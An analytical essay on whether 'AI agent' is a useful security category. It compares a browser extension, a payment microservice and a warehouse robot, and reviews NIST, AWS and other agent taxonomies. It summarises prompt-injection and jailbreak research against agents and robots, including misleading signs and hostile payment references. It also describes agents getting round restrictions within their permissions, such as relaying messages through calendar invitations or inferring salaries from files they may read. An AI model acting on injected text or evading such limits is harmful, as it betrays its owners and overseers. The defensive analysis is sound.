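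Siskind and colleagues claim that most agent failures are "authority failures", in which someone permitted the agent to do something it should never have been able to do. They give no count to support this, but one of the largest thefts of integration tokens in recent years shows how much damage an attacker can do with a service's authority alone.

Drift is a chat product for company websites, owned by the sales-software firm Salesloft. Many customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records, and each connection relied on an OAuth token. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers used stolen Drift tokens to export large amounts of data from 8 August to at least 18 August 2025 (*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, 2025). The attackers then searched the data for passwords and cloud keys that would give them access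 to other systems. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August. Google estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected.

Drift used AI to talk to website visitors, so a customer could reasonably have listed it as an AI agent. The thieves did not need to fool its model, because Salesforce accepted the tokens from anyone who held them. Neither a model that resisted every injected instruction nor a filter for hostile text would have stopped them.

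Older controls made a difference. Okta, an identity company, reported that someone tried to access its Salesforce account with a stolen Drift token but failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved network addresses. Cloudflare, which did lose data, searched the stolen records, found 104 Cloudflare access tokens and replaced them all. Tighter tokens, which identity specialists recommend for agents, and alerts on mass exports would also limit such a theft. These measures apply equally to a microservice without a model.

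The payment service can be attacked through its model or its credential, and a defence against one attack does little against the other. A customer can write an instruction into a payment reference, which works only if the model follows it but doesn't require the credential. Someone who steals the credential can use it directly, without involving the model. The nearest equivalent for the extension is malware that steals the browser's login cookies, which was already common before browsers had agents.

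### The robot: signs, motors and people

A server can reject a refund request that the credential does not authorize, but no similar check happens between the model and the robot's arm. The motor turns when its controller sends current, no matter whom the robot is acting for. Identity still matters when someone gives the robot an order or when the robot fetches data over the network. But identity checks cannot stop someone from misleading the robot with a sign in the aisle, because placing a sign does not require logging in.

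Early research on robots concentrated on attacks by the person giving the orders. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran et al., 2024) introduced RoboPAIR, a program that searches for wording that makes a robot's model accept a harmful command. In tests on a self-driving model, a wheeled research robot and a commercial robot dog, it often achieved a 100% success rate. The attacker speaks to the robot directly, so this is jailbreaking rather than indirect prompt injection. It matters most for robots that take orders from the public.

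Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Jones, Robey and colleagues (2025) found in *Adversarial Attacks on Robotic Vision Language Action Models* that hostile text given once, at the start of a task, could make commonly used models produce any movement in their range, and that the effect often lasted. They also note that such an attack need not refer to anything harmful. A developer can train a chatbot to refuse requests that sound dangerous, but "move the arm 30 centimetres to the left" sounds harmless even when someone is standing in the way.

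For a robot, the closest counterpart to a malicious web page is a sign with misleading instructions. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed such instructions in view of vehicles and drones controlled by vision-language models. Their attacks succeeded up to about 96% of the time against a drone that tracks objects, 82% against a driving system and 68% against a drone choosing where to land. These are best cases for the attacker, and most come from simulation or recorded images, though the researchers also fooled a small real vehicle. The figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's browser figures because they measure different things, but they do show that indirect prompt injection can reach a robot through its camera.

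A check outside the model helps here too. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which uses a separate model, shielded from the attacker's text, to turn general safety rules into exact constraints for the robot's surroundings. Ordinary software then makes the robot's plan satisfy those constraints. Under strong jailbreaking attacks, RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92% to below 2.5%. A rate of 2.5% would still be far too high for a machine that can crush someone.

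Factories were managing dangerous machines long before language models existed. A light curtain, for example, stops a robot arm when a person crosses the beam, whatever caused the arm to move. ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, covers such protections, and its 2025 revision added cybersecurity requirements. This approach fits the advice of Siskind and colleagues to start with unacceptable outcomes and design the system so that they cannot happen. It works best where designers know the workspace in advance. A robot that walks around a home cannot be fenced off from people, and stopping some machines is dangerous. A drone that cuts its motors, for example, can fall on people below.

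Robots can also be attacked in ways that don't involve the language model. In September 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth set-up of several robots from the Chinese company Unitree. Someone within radio range could take full control of a robot, and the attack could spread from one robot to the next. An analyst who studied only the language model would have missed this flaw, just as a test of Drift's chatbot would have missed the token theft.

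### Variants that do not behave like their kind

Product form does not reliably predict risk. It is easy to find a browser extension whose risks are more like a microservice's than another extension's, and there are similar exceptions among microservices and robots.

Another extension might only summarise the current page when the user presses a button, and be unable to click, open other tabs or load anything from the web. A hostile page can corrupt the summary, and the user may believe it, but the page cannot make the extension delete an email or send a bank balance to a stranger. The two extensions might be listed in the same online store and use the same model.

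The risk can also be much higher than usual. Several coding assistants contain their own small browser so the model can preview a website the developer is building. Help Net Security reports that researchers at Forever Security examined five of these assistants and found that each broke one of the three browser rules. In Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop, a single local file could read the rest of the disk, including the keys to the developer's cloud accounts. Codex and VS Code had no fix as of 29 October. Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's reports because, they said, the developer had already agreed to trust the project folder, although Anthropic accepted another firm's report filed a day later. Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research, replied that everyone gives that agreement because an assistant is unusable without it.

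That research found both kinds of failure. In Cursor, the model read a command hidden on a web page and requested permission to run it, which the developer could grant with one keypress. Cursor has since received a fix. The file-reading flaw in the other products depended on gaps in ordinary software checks, and the attack worked after the developer clicked a link. A better-trained model might have helped Cursor's users, but it would not have closed the gaps in the file checks.

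The complaint sorter is a mild case among microservices, since hostile text can only make it put a complaint in the wrong queue. But if a careless administrator has given its token access to the whole complaints database, a thief who steals the token gets every complaint, as with Drift. The service then has a low risk from hostile text and a high risk from a stolen token, and calling it a low-risk microservice would hide the second risk.

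A two-kilogram home robot with a camera, a microphone and a connection to its owner's online account could trip someone, but it is much more likely to do harm by sending out pictures of the bedroom. Like the extension, it has private data, its owner's login and a way to communicate with strangers. Its threat model is therefore closer to the extension's than to that of a machine that lifts boxes, and its maker would learn more from browser security engineers than from people who design safety barriers for industrial machines.

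The read-only extension and the complaint sorter are also more like each other than like most agents of their own type, because hostile text can't make either one take a consequential action.

### What the three systems share

The table below returns to the three original systems, because a variant could easily belong in a different row. "Shared" means that all three have the same weakness or safeguard, even if the details differ. For example, an injected instruction reaches the browser extension as text on a web page, the microservice as a payment reference and the robot as a sign, so a developer needs a different set of attacks to test each one.

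| Systems | What they have in common |
|---|---|
| All three | The model may follow instructions from someone with no right to give them |
| All three | Ordinary code between the model and its tools can block an action, whatever the model produces |
| All three | Flaws in the surrounding software or credentials can let an attacker in without involving the model |
| Extension and microservice | Harm passes through accounts and servers, which can check a credential or refuse a request |
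| Extension and microservice | An attacker can act from anywhere, and pausing the agent is usually safe |
| Extension and robot | Strangers can place content in its surroundings without access to any of the owner's systems |
| Microservice and robot | One organisation normally installs it, decides what it may do and can limit it to a known set of tasks |
| Extension only | It carries one person's live logins across many unrelated websites |
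| Microservice only | Other programs act on its answers automatically, at a volume no person could check |
| Robot only | It can injure someone directly, and an emergency stop may itself cause harm |

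## The argument that the category is too broad, and the replies

The browser extension, the payment microservice and the warehouse robot have a few weaknesses in common and many that they do not share. Critics of the term "AI agent" think the differences settle the matter. They seldom write out their argument in full, but it has four premises:

1. A security analysis needs a threat model.
2. The systems called AI agents differ in what they put at risk, how an attacker can reach them, and whose authority they use.
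3. Controls that suit one of these systems fail or are pointless for another.
4. A category whose members share no threat model cannot support security analysis.

The critics conclude that "AI agent" cannot support security analysis.

Most published criticism stops short of this conclusion. *Lost in Definition*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls "agentic AI" an umbrella term and notes with concern that it covers both a helpful chatbot and a combat-ready swarm. But CSIS would keep the term and have agencies label each system with what it may do and who is accountable for it. CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications firms, told NIST that AI is "a family of related but distinct technologies" and that rules written for one type can do harm when applied to another, but it still discussed the risks of agentic systems as a class.

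### Whether security analysis needs a threat model

The first premise is mostly right. Deciding whether an agent needs human approval for an action requires knowing what the action could damage. But some useful security work doesn't need a threat model for the particular system. An administrator can replace every permanent API key in a company with short-lived tokens without asking what each program does. This practice relies on an analysis of how thieves use stolen keys, but that analysis only had to be done once, and it applies even to programs whose owners have never written a threat model.

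Anthropic told NIST that theoretical threat models are necessary but routinely fail to predict which risks matter in practice. It found that experienced users of Claude Code let actions through automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupted the agent more often. A threat model that relied on the user to review every action would therefore be wrong about experienced users. These findings come from one company's product, and someone supervising a robot may behave differently.

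Most threat models also start with the question of who the attacker is. According to Anthropic, all seven examples in NIST's incident response guidance begin with the words "an attacker". But an agent can do serious damage even when nobody is attacking it, so its threat model has to include the agent itself as a possible source of harm.

### How different the systems and their controls are

The comparison of the three systems supports the second premise. A defender of the category might reply that the differences are superficial, because a model reaches everything through tools. A NIST taxonomy of agent tools does list calendars and robotic arms under the same heading, as ways a model may directly affect its environment. That heading is a reasonable description of what models can do, but it doesn't separate mistakes that can be reversed, such as a wrong calendar entry, from those that can't,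 such as a crushed hand. Even Anthropic, which treats agents as a class, says its own agent products have different security profiles and need different controls.

However, the second premise is true of almost any category. Two browser extensions can differ in all the same ways, and so can two copies of one extension if a student uses one and a bank's treasurer uses the other. If such differences disqualified a category, they would also disqualify "browser extension", and analysts would have to study every installation from scratch.

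Critics can answer that breadth is a matter of degree. Someone who learns that a system is a browser extension knows roughly where it runs and that hostile text is likely to come from web pages, while someone who learns only that it is an AI agent doesn't even know whether it has a body. This is a fair answer, but critics who give it can no longer claim that a category is useless unless one threat model fits all its members. The dispute is then about how much the members need to have in common.

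The third premise is true of many controls, such as approval prompts and emergency stops, but not all. Wallsten and Oh Lam reviewed the filings to NIST and found that Perplexity, the Frontier Model Forum, Elastic and CrowdStrike all wanted at least one layer of fixed rules outside the model. Two think tanks cited attacks that were adapted to the target's defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time. A layer of fixed rules could stop the extension from clicking a bank's transfer button, the microservice from paying a new account, or the robot from entering an area where people work.

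BSA, a software trade group, seems to disagree. Cybersecurity Dive reports that BSA listed four threats unique to agents. One is that agents are hard to control with rules because their behaviour is "non-deterministic", meaning they can respond differently to the same input. The two views are compatible if the rules apply to actions. A programmer can't write a rule for every series of steps that might lead a model to issue a refund, but a rule against refunds over 200 euros without a person's approval works for all of them.

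One might object that the three systems share only the name of this control. The extension's developer would write a list of permitted websites, while the robot's developer would define an area on the warehouse floor and a maximum speed, and neither could use the other's work. Anthropic partly agrees. It considers training and attack detection fairly general, but says that controls built into a product depend on who uses it and how, which makes them hard to standardise from outside.

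A control shared across agents also supports the category only if it isn't equally good advice for all software. CCIA recommends that an agent meant to read reports be unable to change or delete them, but an ordinary report viewer should have the same restriction. Advice to check a program's own decisions because a stranger may have influenced them is much more specific to agents.

### Threats that agents have in common

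The best reply to the critics is that the fourth premise sets too high a standard for a category. They have shown that no complete threat model fits every agent, but to prove that the category can't support any analysis, they would have to show that nothing belongs in every agent's threat model.

In every agent, a model chooses actions under authority that someone has delegated to it. Even the warehouse robot moves boxes because its operator has permitted it to. This creates two threats. An outsider may plant instructions that change the model's choices, or the model may, on its own, use its authority in a way the owner never intended.

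The outsider uses indirect prompt injection, and there is good evidence that it works against different kinds of software agent. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against agents that called tools, wrote code or operated a computer. An attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and the attack passed a test of concealment. About 3% of attempts succeeded, and all 13 models were vulnerable, with success rates between 0.5% and 8.5%. Some strategies worked on several families of models and for several kinds of harm, so the developer of one agent can learn from attacks on another.

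The contestants could see the agent's whole conversation, which a real attacker usually can't, so the rates may not apply outside the competition. The competition included no robots, so the evidence about them comes from the separate experiments with misleading signs.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, told NIST that indirect prompt injection "has no analog in conventional security". That goes too far, since SQL injection is a close analogue.

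A better objection is that the threat doesn't match the category. An agent that reads only its owner's words is not exposed to indirect prompt injection, while a chatbot that summarises web pages is, so perhaps analysts should talk about "models that read untrusted text" instead. But agents that read nothing from strangers are rare, and Anthropic points out that a manipulated agent takes a bad action rather than just giving a bad answer, as a chatbot would. The systems that are exposed to injection and can also take actions are, with few exceptions, the ones people call agents.

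### Harm within granted permissions

Anthropic gives three examples of agents that do harm without an attacker. In one, a user asks an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a particular person. The user means only the emails that fit both descriptions, but the agent deletes those that fit either. Suppose 900 emails arrived last month and the person has sent 300 in total, 40 of them last month. The agent would delete 1,160 emails when the user wanted to delete only 40. The agent arguably read the request correctly, and Anthropic admits that whether something counts as a failure often depends on what the user intended.

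In the second example, an agent can edit a calendar but has no access to email. It discovers that it can pass on a message by writing it in the description of an invitation to a one-to-one meeting. The calendar accepts the change because the agent has permission to make it. If the administrator withheld email to keep the agent from contacting staff, the agent has got around that restriction without breaking any access rule.

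The third is the salary example from the microservice comparison, in which an agent barred from the personnel system worked out people's pay from documents it was allowed to read. A rule about individual files can't prevent this, because the agent learns the salaries only by combining files.

Neither credential checks nor a detector for injected instructions would have helped in any of these cases, because they involved no stolen credentials or hostile text. The payment microservice and the robot could go wrong in the same way. The microservice might refund every failed payment when told to clear its list of them, and the robot might stack the boxes in front of a fire door when told to keep an aisle clear.

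Anthropic argues that this kind of failure barely existed in traditional software, because software does not pursue objectives. The salary example is less new than this suggests, since database specialists have long known that people can combine permitted answers to work out a forbidden one. A curious employee with the same files could also have found the salaries. With an agent, though, the program itself may find such a combination while trying to finish an ordinary task. Fisher also warns that agents with broad access may use unexpected tools or data and end up deleting entire datasets. Neither he nor Anthropic gives figures for how often this happens.

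One could say that the administrators in these examples simply set the permissions badly. In the calendar case, an administrator who wanted to prevent messages should have blocked edits to invitations that other people would see. But the administrator would then have to think of every route in advance, and people use agents partly because agents find routes nobody has thought of. Anthropic likewise says that an agent's ability to find paths the user did not spell out makes it useful and also produces the harm.

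These two threats are enough to refute the fourth premise, but they don't amount to a threat model. Anthropic points out that a model that follows an injected instruction fails in the same way whether it runs in a tight sandbox or has broad access to files and stored credentials, but the consequences differ. It therefore recommends asking how much damage a compromised model could do, as well as whether someone can compromise it. Nobody can say how much damage AI agents in general could do. The critics can still conclude, more narrowly, that the category cannot support a complete threat model, and Anthropic largely agrees in its filing.

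### Web applications and connected devices

Security engineers already use categories that are too broad for a complete threat model. "Web application" covers a personal blog, a bank's payment site and a hospital's booking system. Visitors can type hostile text into any of them, so all three should keep database commands separate from user input. All three should also check that a visitor is allowed to see a page before sending it. OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, has published lists of the most serious risks to web applications since 2003. The lists help both the blogger and the bank, but the bank still has to work out how to recognise a fraudulent transfer.

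"Internet-connected device" is a closer comparison, since some connected devices can hurt people. Since April 2024, UK law has banned universal default passwords on most consumer connected devices. Manufacturers must also tell people how to report security flaws and how long they will provide security updates. These duties suit both a doorbell camera and a light bulb. The law exempts medical devices, which have their own rules, so a broad baseline may need exceptions where mistakes can injure someone.

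A baseline for agents could require developers to assume that anything an outsider may have written could influence the model. It could also require a check outside the model before any action with serious consequences, a limited credential that belongs to the agent alone, and a log of whose authority each action used. The makers of all three systems could meet these requirements, although the credential would do less for the robot than for the others. A requirement that someone can switch the agent off instantly would not suit every agent, because switching off a drone in flight would be dangerous. It would be better to require that a person can always bring the agent to a safe state.

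SQL injection and default passwords have reliable fixes, but prompt injection does not, so the comparison makes agents look easier to secure than they are. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) calls prompt injection "a currently unsolved weakness in large language models". A baseline for agents therefore has to focus on limiting the consequences of an injection. Because agents differ most in those consequences, the baseline will probably have to be shorter and more general than the advice for web applications.

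### Whether early rules would lock in designs

Some companies would rather not settle the category yet. Anthropic thinks the lack of a rigorous definition is "in some ways" a healthy sign, because developers are still trying many kinds of agent. It warns that overly prescriptive rules could lock in particular designs before anyone knows which work best. TechNet, another technology trade group, made nearly the same argument, warning that premature mandates "could freeze security approaches in place", according to Cybersecurity Dive. TechNet also opposed "one-size-fits-all requirements", which sounds much like the critics' complaint that the category is too broad.

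This objection is to prescribing designs, so one can accept it and still keep the category. It may be a bigger problem for the critics than for their opponents. Suppose a regulator followed the critics' advice and wrote separate rules for chat assistants, browsing agents, coding agents and groups of agents. A developer with a new kind of agent would have no rules to follow, or would have to reshape the product to fit an existing class. If a rule instead required that hostile text must not be able to trigger an irreversible payment by any agent, it would still apply to the new one.

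CCIA and TechNet both favour rules of this kind, which state a result and leave the method open, and both cite aviation as a model. But somebody has to measure the result. CCIA says that methods for evaluating agents are at an early stage, and Anthropic says there is no agreed way to measure how much agent security is improving. An inspector can test whether a particular text triggers a payment, but no set of tests could show that no text ever will. For now, a regulator might have to accept evidence about the agent's design instead, such as proof that the part that reads strangers' text has no access to payments.

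Designs can also become fixed without government involvement. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol in late 2024 and says companies across the industry adopted it within months. Anthropic cites this as evidence that industry can set standards faster than formal bodies can, but the rapid adoption also shows how quickly other firms can come to depend on one company's design. Anthropic has since donated the protocol to the Linux Foundation. Bad habits can become fixed too. Anthropic notes that people took years to learn not to put credit card numbers in emails, which seems a good reason to issue some simple rules early.

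Most respondents to NIST wanted something between a new regime and no rules. Wallsten and Oh Lam found that the most common position was to add agent-specific guidance to NIST's existing frameworks, a view shared by Amazon, Microsoft and many others. The respondents also treated agents as categorically different from both traditional software and chatbots. These positions can be consistent, because an agent is mostly ordinary software, which the existing frameworks cover, and the added guidance would cover the part that is new.

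Respondents usually argued that agents are different because they combine non-deterministic reasoning, delegated authority, lasting memory and many steps taken at machine speed. An agent that forgets everything after each task is still an agent, so the list describes a typical agent better than it defines the class. Boston Consulting Group told NIST that security now depends less on a model's output than on the actions a system has permission to take. Wallsten and Oh Lam call this the best statement of why agents are distinct, but it also supports the critics' claim that the category is too broad, because permissions vary widely between agents.

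Wallsten and Oh Lam worry less about large firms capturing the process than about the process itself creating lock-in. The filings came from firms that supply many different parts of an agent, and Wallsten and Oh Lam think no part is concentrated enough for one firm to dictate the framework. But several firms are promoting their own approaches to agent identity. Whichever approach NIST chooses will become the default that everyone else has to build for, giving the firm behind it a lasting advantage. Only one filer, the app developers' association ACT, directly mentioned the burden on small firms.

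All these groups prefer voluntary guidance, which is unsurprising because they have a stake in the outcome. Trade associations represent the companies that would have to comply, and Anthropic sells several kinds of agent. The groups could still be right that it is too early to prescribe designs.

### Four uses for the category

People use the term "AI agent" for several purposes, and it can be too broad for one of them and suitable for another.

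| Purpose | Is "AI agent" too broad? | What else people need to know |
|---|---|---|
| A complete threat model | Yes | The tools, permissions, input and surroundings of one deployment |
| A baseline of controls | No, if the baseline is short and mostly states results | Whether the agent can injure someone |
| Incident statistics | Not for collecting reports, but too broad for comparing totals | What caused each incident, and how many agents are in use |
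| Law and procurement | Not for deciding who must assess risks, but too broad for prescribing controls | What the agent may do, and who is responsible for it |

Anyone compiling incident statistics must also decide what counts as an incident. Anthropic says that the US government's definition centres on events "without lawful authority" that endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. The company argues that neither part fits its examples, because the agents had permission and often did harm in the world rather than to data. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Microsoft also thinks the definition doesn't fit an authorized agent that causes harm.

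Anthropic overstates this slightly. The user who lost 1,120 emails they wanted to keep certainly lost the availability of information. The underlying statute, the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, also counts violations of security policy as incidents, so the salary case might qualify if the employer had a policy against such inferences. But security staff who watch for intruders would probably miss both cases, so neither would appear in the statistics.

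Even with a better definition, a single total could mislead. A register might record 100 incidents involving AI agents in one year: 60 in which thieves used stolen credentials, 25 caused by injected instructions, and 15 in which the agent did harm within its permissions. The next year, companies might use better credentials and cut the first group to 25, while injections double to 50 and the last group stays at 15. The total would fall from 100 to 90, even though incidents in which the model made a harmful choice would rise from 40 to 65.

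Incident rates are even harder to compare, since a microservice may handle more requests in an hour than a robot handles in a month, so a ranking by incidents per request could easily reverse a ranking by incidents per machine. Collecting the reports in one place still makes sense, because someone who reads about an instruction hidden in an email and another on a warehouse sign may notice that they are the same attack. Anthropic wants NIST to help companies share data on incidents and on how well controls work. Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network proposed a shared database of AI vulnerabilities.

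In procurement, the breadth of the term can cost the buyer money. CSIS describes defence tenders that ask for "agentic capabilities" without saying what the system must do. One vendor can offer little more than a chatbot and another a system with far more autonomy than the buyer expects, and both meet the requirement. Vendors can also call simple automation an agent to make it sound impressive, or call a powerful system an assistant to avoid scrutiny. A sharper definition would stop some of this, but the systems that met it would still have very different powers. CSIS therefore wants vendors to state what their systems can do, and wants a record of the authority delegated to each system and the people responsible for it.

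Buyers in a particular industry may need more than this. According to the Cybersecurity Dive report, two American banking associations asked NIST for voluntary guidance that doesn't favour any technology, but also for material specific to finance, such as how agents should deal securely with counterparties. A bank could use the general guidance for an office-assistant agent but would need the financial material for one that trades assets.

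A law could use the broad category to decide who has a duty and let the details of that duty vary by agent. For example, it could require anyone who deploys an AI agent to record what the agent can change, whose authority it uses and how someone can stop it. The operators of the extension, the microservice and the robot would produce very different records, but each would be useful to an inspector. A law that instead required every operator to keep all of an agent's input for five years might help investigate a disputed refund, but it would also require the owner of a home robot to keep five years of video recorded inside the home.

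## Proposed taxonomies and how well they work

A company or regulator that wants to treat some agents differently from others needs a way to classify them. Existing proposals sort agents by what their tools can reach, how many agents work together, how much a person supervises them, whose authority they use, or what kind of product they are. Some score agents on many properties at once.

A taxonomy is useful for security if developers can use an agent's class to decide which controls to install. It also helps if outsiders, such as buyers or inspectors, can work out the class without relying on the vendor's word, and if two assessors would choose the same class. Critics of the term "AI agent" would add that the browser extension, the payment microservice and the warehouse robot should be in different classes, but separating them has little value unless the classes also help developers protect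 them.

### Access

In January 2025, NIST gathered about 140 experts to discuss a taxonomy of the tools that agents use. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, published that August, lists seven criteria from the workshop for sorting tools, including what a tool does, how much harm it could cause, how reliably a model can use it and how easily someone can monitor it. NIST did not choose one, but it worked out two examples.

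The first example sorts tools by function into eleven types under three headings: perception, reasoning and action. Perception has one type, sensors, which covers both internet searches and a robot's view of the physical world. Reasoning has three types: planning, analysis and the management of resources such as memory. The other seven are actions: logging in, operating a computer's interface, running code, using software extensions such as a calendar, using physical extensions such as a robotic arm, phoning people, and interacting with other agents.

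Anyone with a list of an agent's tools can apply this scheme, and it easily separates the three systems. It is much less useful for choosing controls. A tool that reads a calendar and one that can delete every entry are both software extensions, and NIST acknowledges that tools of the same type may be more or less constrained. Most agents also have tools of several types. The list works better as an inventory. A developer could give it to customers or use it to sort reports of flaws, roughly as NIST intended.

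The second example is a grid that combines what a tool may change with whether its surroundings are trusted. NIST filled it with typical systems:

| | Read only | Constrained write | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted environment | Chatbot that retrieves documents | Use of one application through its interface | Coding agent in a trusted repository |
| Untrusted environment | Research agent that reads the open web | Browser use | Use of a whole computer |

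The grid is more useful for security because it covers whether a stranger's text reaches the model and whether the model has a tool that can do damage, which are two of the conditions for injected text to do harm. But "trusted" is hard to apply. The payment microservice reads only its own company's records, so its developer would probably put it in the top row, but a cautious assessor would put it in the bottom row because those records contain payment references that customers typed. The read-only column also looks safer than it is, since a read-only tool can still leak data.

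The extension and the robot both fall in the cell for constrained write access in an untrusted environment, though only the robot can physically injure someone. NIST presents the grid as a starting point and says a risk taxonomy would require knowledge of specific deployments.

### Number of agents

NIST is also planning classes that would come with official controls. Its SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of security and privacy controls, and an overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular technology or setting. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five proposed overlays, including one for single agents and one for multi-agent systems.

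Neither agent overlay exists yet. When NIST last updated the project page, on 20 October 2026, it still listed both as proposed use cases. The only outline it had posted was for predictive AI, such as software that screens loan applications.

The descriptions give little idea of how the single-agent and multi-agent overlays will differ. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes both kinds of system as making decisions autonomously and acting with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals. It adds that the agents in multi-agent systems coordinate their actions. According to ExecutiveGov, the concept paper's examples include an office copilot that creates calendar entries or streamlines workflows.

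The extension, the microservice and the robot each contain one agent, so all three would get the same overlay. That overlay might suit the robot poorly, because NIST says the overlays focus on protecting information and users, and a warehouse worker standing in the robot's path may not be a user or someone whose data the robot holds. A defender could reply that organisations are supposed to adjust an overlay to their own circumstances. One overlay could require a check before any action with serious consequences and let each operator define "serious". This could work, but the controls would then depend much more on the operator's definition than on the agent's class.

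Classifying systems by their number of agents can also give a perverse result. Splitting the mailbox assistant into separate parts for reading and sending mail makes it much safer, as the experiments on architecture showed. But the split might also turn it into a multi-agent system, and the multi-agent overlay may well be the stricter one.

### Autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user. They sort agents into five levels by the role that remains for the user. They illustrate every level with the same agent and the same request, in which the user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy.

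At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the research and calls on the agent for help, perhaps to summarise a report. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who divides the work with the agent and can edit its contributions or take over at any time. At level 3 the agent plans and does the work but consults the user about preferences. The user can pause it and request changes, but may not be able to take over. At level 4 the user is an approver, and the agent contacts them only when it gets stuck or needs permission for something risky. At level 5 the user is an observer, and the agent makes all the decisions.

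The agent has the same model and tools throughout, which supports Feng and colleagues' main claim that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. The researchers also distinguish autonomy from agency, which depends on the actions an agent can take. An agent that runs all day unsupervised with only a calculator has high autonomy but low agency.

An agent's level can't determine which controls it needs. The calculator agent could be at level 5 and need hardly any, while a level 2 assistant with access to a mailbox could forward the owner's invoices to a thief.

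The order of the levels is also a problem for security. The most important factor against indirect prompt injection is whether the agent needs someone's approval before it takes a harmful action. At level 1 it needs the user's approval. At level 2 it can work on its share of the task while the user does something else, and the description doesn't require approval for each step. A level 4 agent that asks before every payment could therefore be safer than a level 2 agent that doesn't. The order does make sense for Feng and colleagues' purpose, which was to help developers decide how users should control an agent.

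The names of the levels can also mislead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, describes Feng and colleagues' autonomy scale and a second one. Feng and colleagues put "collaborator" at level 2 and "consultant" at level 3, but the second scale reverses them, because one scale names the AI's role and the other names the user's. A buyer who asked for a "consultant-level" agent could therefore get either of two quite different products.

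*The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, from Amazon Web Services, connects autonomy to controls much more closely. It divides agents into four scopes and illustrates each with a calendar assistant. In scope 1, the assistant can look for times when two colleagues are free, but a person has to book the meeting. In scope 2, it proposes a time and sends the invitation once the user approves. In scope 3, the user asks for a meeting and the assistant books it without asking again. In scope 4, the assistant finds a time and books the meeting without a user request, after another agent summarises a video call in which six people agreed to meet on Friday.

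For each scope, AWS lists controls under six headings, such as identity, logging and orchestration. For logging, scope 1 starts with local activity logs. Scope 2 adds a record of who approved what, scope 3 adds a full log of actions and the model's reasoning, and scope 4 adds continuous monitoring of behaviour. A developer who knows the scope can start work from these lists, which the other schemes so far don't allow.

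Some of this connection is true by definition, though. Scope 2 consists of agents that need approval before they change anything, and its main control is an approval system. The scope therefore describes a control the developer has already chosen, and gives little help in deciding whether the agent should have it. The same is true of "constrained write" in NIST's grid, since a developer moves an agent into that column by constraining it.

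AWS also distinguishes agency from autonomy and says that an agent can have a lot of one and little of the other. Yet each of its four scopes combines equal levels of the two: none with none, limited with limited, high with high and full with full. Four levels of each would give 16 combinations, so 12 have no scope. For example, an agent that starts by itself every night and only reads server logs belongs in scope 1 by its agency and scope 4 by its autonomy. *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (Huang, 2025) proposed a version with more dimensions within months of the original.

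### Identity

*An Identity Security taxonomy for Agentic AI* (Srinivas, 2025), a post for the password-manager company 1Password, sorts agents by three questions. The first is whether the agent interacts with other services through a browser, as a person would, or through programming interfaces. The second is whether it runs on a device such as a laptop or remotely in a cloud. The third is whether it runs on behalf of an individual employee, the company internally, or the company in a product for its customers. Together, the answers give twelve classes.

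The answers affect the controls, at least for credentials. An agent in a browser may need passwords or passkeys and a secure way to fill them in, while a program usually needs API keys or tokens. An agent on a managed laptop may inherit its user's credentials, which is less likely in the cloud. A website can often tell whether a visitor is using a browser or an API, so outsiders can learn part of this too.

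The scheme puts the three systems in different classes, although it was clearly designed for office software. In the scheme, agents interact with "applications and services", so a motor doesn't fit naturally. It also leaves out the consumer who installs the extension at home, since the only individual in it is an employee.

More important, the answers to the questions don't show how much an agent may do or whether its name will appear in the logs. Srinivas would put an extension that uses Maria's login in the same class as one that uses recorded delegation limited to a single mailbox. He also assumes "for simplicity" that each agent uses either a browser or programming interfaces, though he acknowledges that an agent may use both.

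### Product type

Most buyers already sort agents by product type because vendors sell them that way. *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026) scores 100 agents in ten classes, including coding agents, browser agents, work copilots and customer-facing conversational agents. It rates each agent on how easily someone could compromise it, how much damage a compromise could do and how good its defences are. The report comes from Adversa AI, an AI security company, and the scores are its own judgements rather than measured attack success rates.

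Some classes were informative. Agents that control a whole computer were the most capable and the least defended, and none scored any points for checking its output. Work copilots were among the best defended. But coding agents formed two groups, with autonomous ones averaging 8.1 for exposure to attack and interactive ones 5.6. Browser agents were spread across all four combinations of high or low exposure and strong or weak defences, with at least two in each, and Neelou and colleagues call buying decisions based on membership of this class alone "essentially uninformative".

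They conclude that whether an agent executes tools, and whether it does so in a sandbox, predict more than its class or vendor does. Tool execution alone accounts for 76% of the variation in their damage scores. That figure probably overstates its importance, because the scores reflect what an agent could do if compromised, so an agent that can run tools would score high almost by definition. The conclusion still agrees with the experiments on agent design.

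Outsiders can identify an agent's class more easily than its defences. Neelou and colleagues found public evidence for only 17% of the defence points they gave. Classifying agents by whether they have a sandbox might predict risk better than classifying them by whether they are browser agents, but a buyer often has to take the vendor's word that the sandbox exists.

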